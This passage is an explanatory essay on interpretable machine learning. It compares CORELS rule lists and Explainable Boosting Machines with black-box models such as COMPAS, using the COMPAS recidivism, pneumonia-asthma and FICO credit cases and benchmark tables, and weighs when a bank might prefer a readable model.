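Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, asked whether a readable model could match COMPAS. Their program, CORELS, looks for the list of if-then rules that minimises:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.005, an extra rule has to correct at least half a percent of the training cases to earn its place. There are far too many lists to try them all. CORELS builds lists rule by rule and calculates the lowest total that any completion of a partial list could reach. If a finished list already does better, it discards the partial list and every completion of it. The final list therefore comes with a proof that no other list made from the same conditions has a lower total on the training data. For Broward County, one result was:

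1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

In tests on people left out of the training data, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. The standard deviation across the ten tests was nearly 2 points for each, so the two were about equally accurate. Both accuracies were low. By ProPublica's counts, 55% of the defendants did not reoffend, so always predicting "no arrest" would be right 55% of the time. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) cites an experiment in which people recruited online, working from short descriptions of defendants, were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%.

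The rule lists do not use race, but they made the same unequal errors as COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this is because black defendants in the data were younger and had more prior crimes, an average of 4.4, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. The gap in error rates that ProPublica found is real, but a model can produce it without using race. A readable model isn't necessarily fair, but anyone can see which rules produce the gap and argue about whether a court should use them, which is harder with COMPAS. The researchers did not recommend using these lists.

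The dispute over ProPublica's conclusions is not fully resolved. The criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argued in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016) that ProPublica's finding came from faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias in COMPAS. But if COMPAS relies on answers about jobs or money that are correlated with race, many people would call that a racial effect, and nobody outside the company can measure it. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found an important error in the data on reoffending within two years, which many researchers had used. *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) warns that datasets of this kind can contain many measurement biases and errors. The tie between CORELS and COMPAS is good evidence that the secret model added nothing on these records, but weaker evidence about how either would perform elsewhere.

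### A curve for every feature

Three rules are too crude for many problems. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which Microsoft released in its InterpretML package, is a more flexible model that people can still read. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, give its form as:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the predicted average outcome, and g converts it to a scale on which contributions add up, such as log-odds for a yes-or-no outcome. β₀ is a starting value. Each fⱼ is a curve showing what one feature contributes at each of its values, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid showing what a pair of features contributes together.

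Training builds the curves through many small corrections to the predictions. The program makes one correction using only income, then another using only missed payments, and cycles through the features many times. Because each correction is tiny, the order of the features hardly matters, and the model spreads the effect more evenly across correlated features. The program then looks for pairs of features whose joint effect the separate curves do not capture.

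The finished model works like a set of lookup tables. If an EBM learned the loan formula exactly, its starting value could be 1.7, the average applicant's score. For the refused applicant, the tables would give −0.5 for an income of 30 thousand and −0.9 for two missed payments, bringing the score to 0.3. These match SHAP's values, but nobody has to estimate them afterwards, because the model adds them to produce its score. An EBM can also represent x₁ × x₂, which the additive surrogate couldn't, because it can use a grid for the pair. It can't represent an interaction among three features.

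Nori and colleagues compared EBMs with other models on five datasets. The table gives each model's AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Dataset | Rows | EBM | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 0.916 | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.870 | 0.864 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
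| Telecom customers leaving | 7,043 | 0.851 | 0.804 | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.835 |
| Adult income | 32,561 | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.922 | 0.928 |
| Credit card fraud | 284,807 | 0.975 | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.685 |

The EBM came first or tied for first on four of the five datasets and was 0.006 behind XGBoost on the fifth. This supports Rudin's claim about structured data, but the test was small and EBM's own developers ran it. They left every model on default settings, which probably explains LightGBM's very poor result on fraud. A specialist would have tuned the black boxes, though the EBM's defaults also favoured speed over accuracy. The heart disease dataset has so few rows that the models' ranking on it could easily change with different patients.

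EBMs can also be hard to read. Charran (2023), in *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance*, reports that they sometimes include spurious feature pairs or have one feature that dominates all the pairs. The reader of a model with 30 features has to look at 30 curves as well as the grids for the pairs. The data scientists who used InterpretML to look for planted faults missed most of them, although the charts showed exactly what the model did.

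### Pneumonia, asthma and a credit competition

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a hospital project of the 1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of their models, made of readable rules, learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. The pattern was real because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. Using the model to send such patients home could have killed them.

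A neural network was the most accurate model in that project, but the team decided not to use it on patients. It had probably learned the same pattern about asthma, and nobody could tell what other patterns like it the network had learned. Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, with the kind of model that EBMs implement. The asthma pattern appeared again, but now doctors could see it as one term in the model and change it without affecting the rest.

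Ordinary accuracy tests would not have caught this fault, because the test patients had received the same intensive care. A post-hoc method might have caught it, because a partial dependence plot for asthma would probably have sloped the wrong way. But an analyst would have had to choose to plot asthma, and would then have had no simple way to correct the network. With either an interpretable model or a post-hoc method, somebody who knows medicine has to notice that the result makes no sense.

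The credit-scoring company FICO ran a public competition on explainable machine learning in 2018. Rudin says the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but FICO's announcement describes the task as building models that were both accurate and explainable. FICO lists winners from IBM, Duke and New York University. Rudin's team at Duke entered an interpretable model that grouped related features, gave each group its own small risk score and combined the scores into a final one. The model won a recognition prize, and Rudin reports that black boxes performed no better on the data.

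The team's paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), explains why the data suited such a model. Each of the 23 features already meant something to a person, so algorithms didn't have to discover useful features, and in such cases most algorithms do about equally well. A lender with similar data should expect the same, but the result is little evidence of how well an interpretable model would do on raw transaction records.

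### Newer models for tables

*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) still describes EBMs as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost and random forests, but it cites earlier work for this. Black-box models have since improved. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a network they had trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, beat all previous methods by a wide margin on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Average results like these don't show how large the gap would be on a particular bank's data, and on some datasets there may be none. But they make it riskier to assume that every good method will perform about the same on tabular data, which was a reasonable assumption in 2019.

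### Images, text and language models

Rudin's argument is weakest for inputs such as pixels, which mean nothing individually, so a short list of rules about them would be useless. She accepts that deep learning has major advantages in accuracy on images, and her answer is a network with a prototype layer. During training, the network picks out parts of the training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, as prototypes. It then classifies a new bird by comparing parts of its picture with these prototypes and adding up the weighted similarities. Because the prototypes are part of the calculation, the network needs no separate explanation afterwards. Rudin reports that its accuracy was close to that of the original networks.

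This improves on a saliency map, but a deep network still measures the similarity. A viewer can see that the network matched one bird's head to another, but not whether it compared the colour, the shape of the beak or the leaves behind the birds. That part of the model is still a black box and needs the same tests as any other.

Text is harder still, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. Rudin did not discuss large language models in 2018, and no readable model can do what they do. Someone who wants a program to summarise contracts has to use a black box or go without. For a narrower task, a bank could use a language model to extract a few facts from a letter, such as whether the applicant has lost a job, and feed them into a readable formula. An employee could then check the facts against the letter, although the extraction would remain a black box.

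### Questions that settle the choice

The bank most needs to know how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model on its own data. Rudin proposed requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. Her stronger proposal would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A bank can run the comparison without waiting for a law, but it should tune both models with equal effort.

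It should also apply Lipton's test, and check that the people involved can work through the supposedly interpretable model in the time they have.

An interpretable model is more useful when someone has to combine its output with facts the model doesn't have. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so a judge has to allow for it separately. That is difficult without knowing how much weight the score already gives to age and criminal history. This matters much less if the model handles thousands of routine cases without human review.

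The choice also depends on who can test the model. A bank can check explanations by rerunning its own black box, but the applicant usually can't, and the defendants in Broward County couldn't either. Publishing a readable formula lets outsiders test the model but gives away a trade secret. It also won't reveal every kind of unfairness. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, whose comments Rudin and colleagues answer, argued that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to find in a simple model than in a black box.

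Finally, the bank has to weigh wrong predictions against wrong explanations. Suppose a black box would decide 50 more of 10,000 applications correctly than an EBM, and the bank refuses 3,000 of the 10,000. It has to decide whether getting those 50 decisions right justifies sending 3,000 people reasons it can't be sure are correct.
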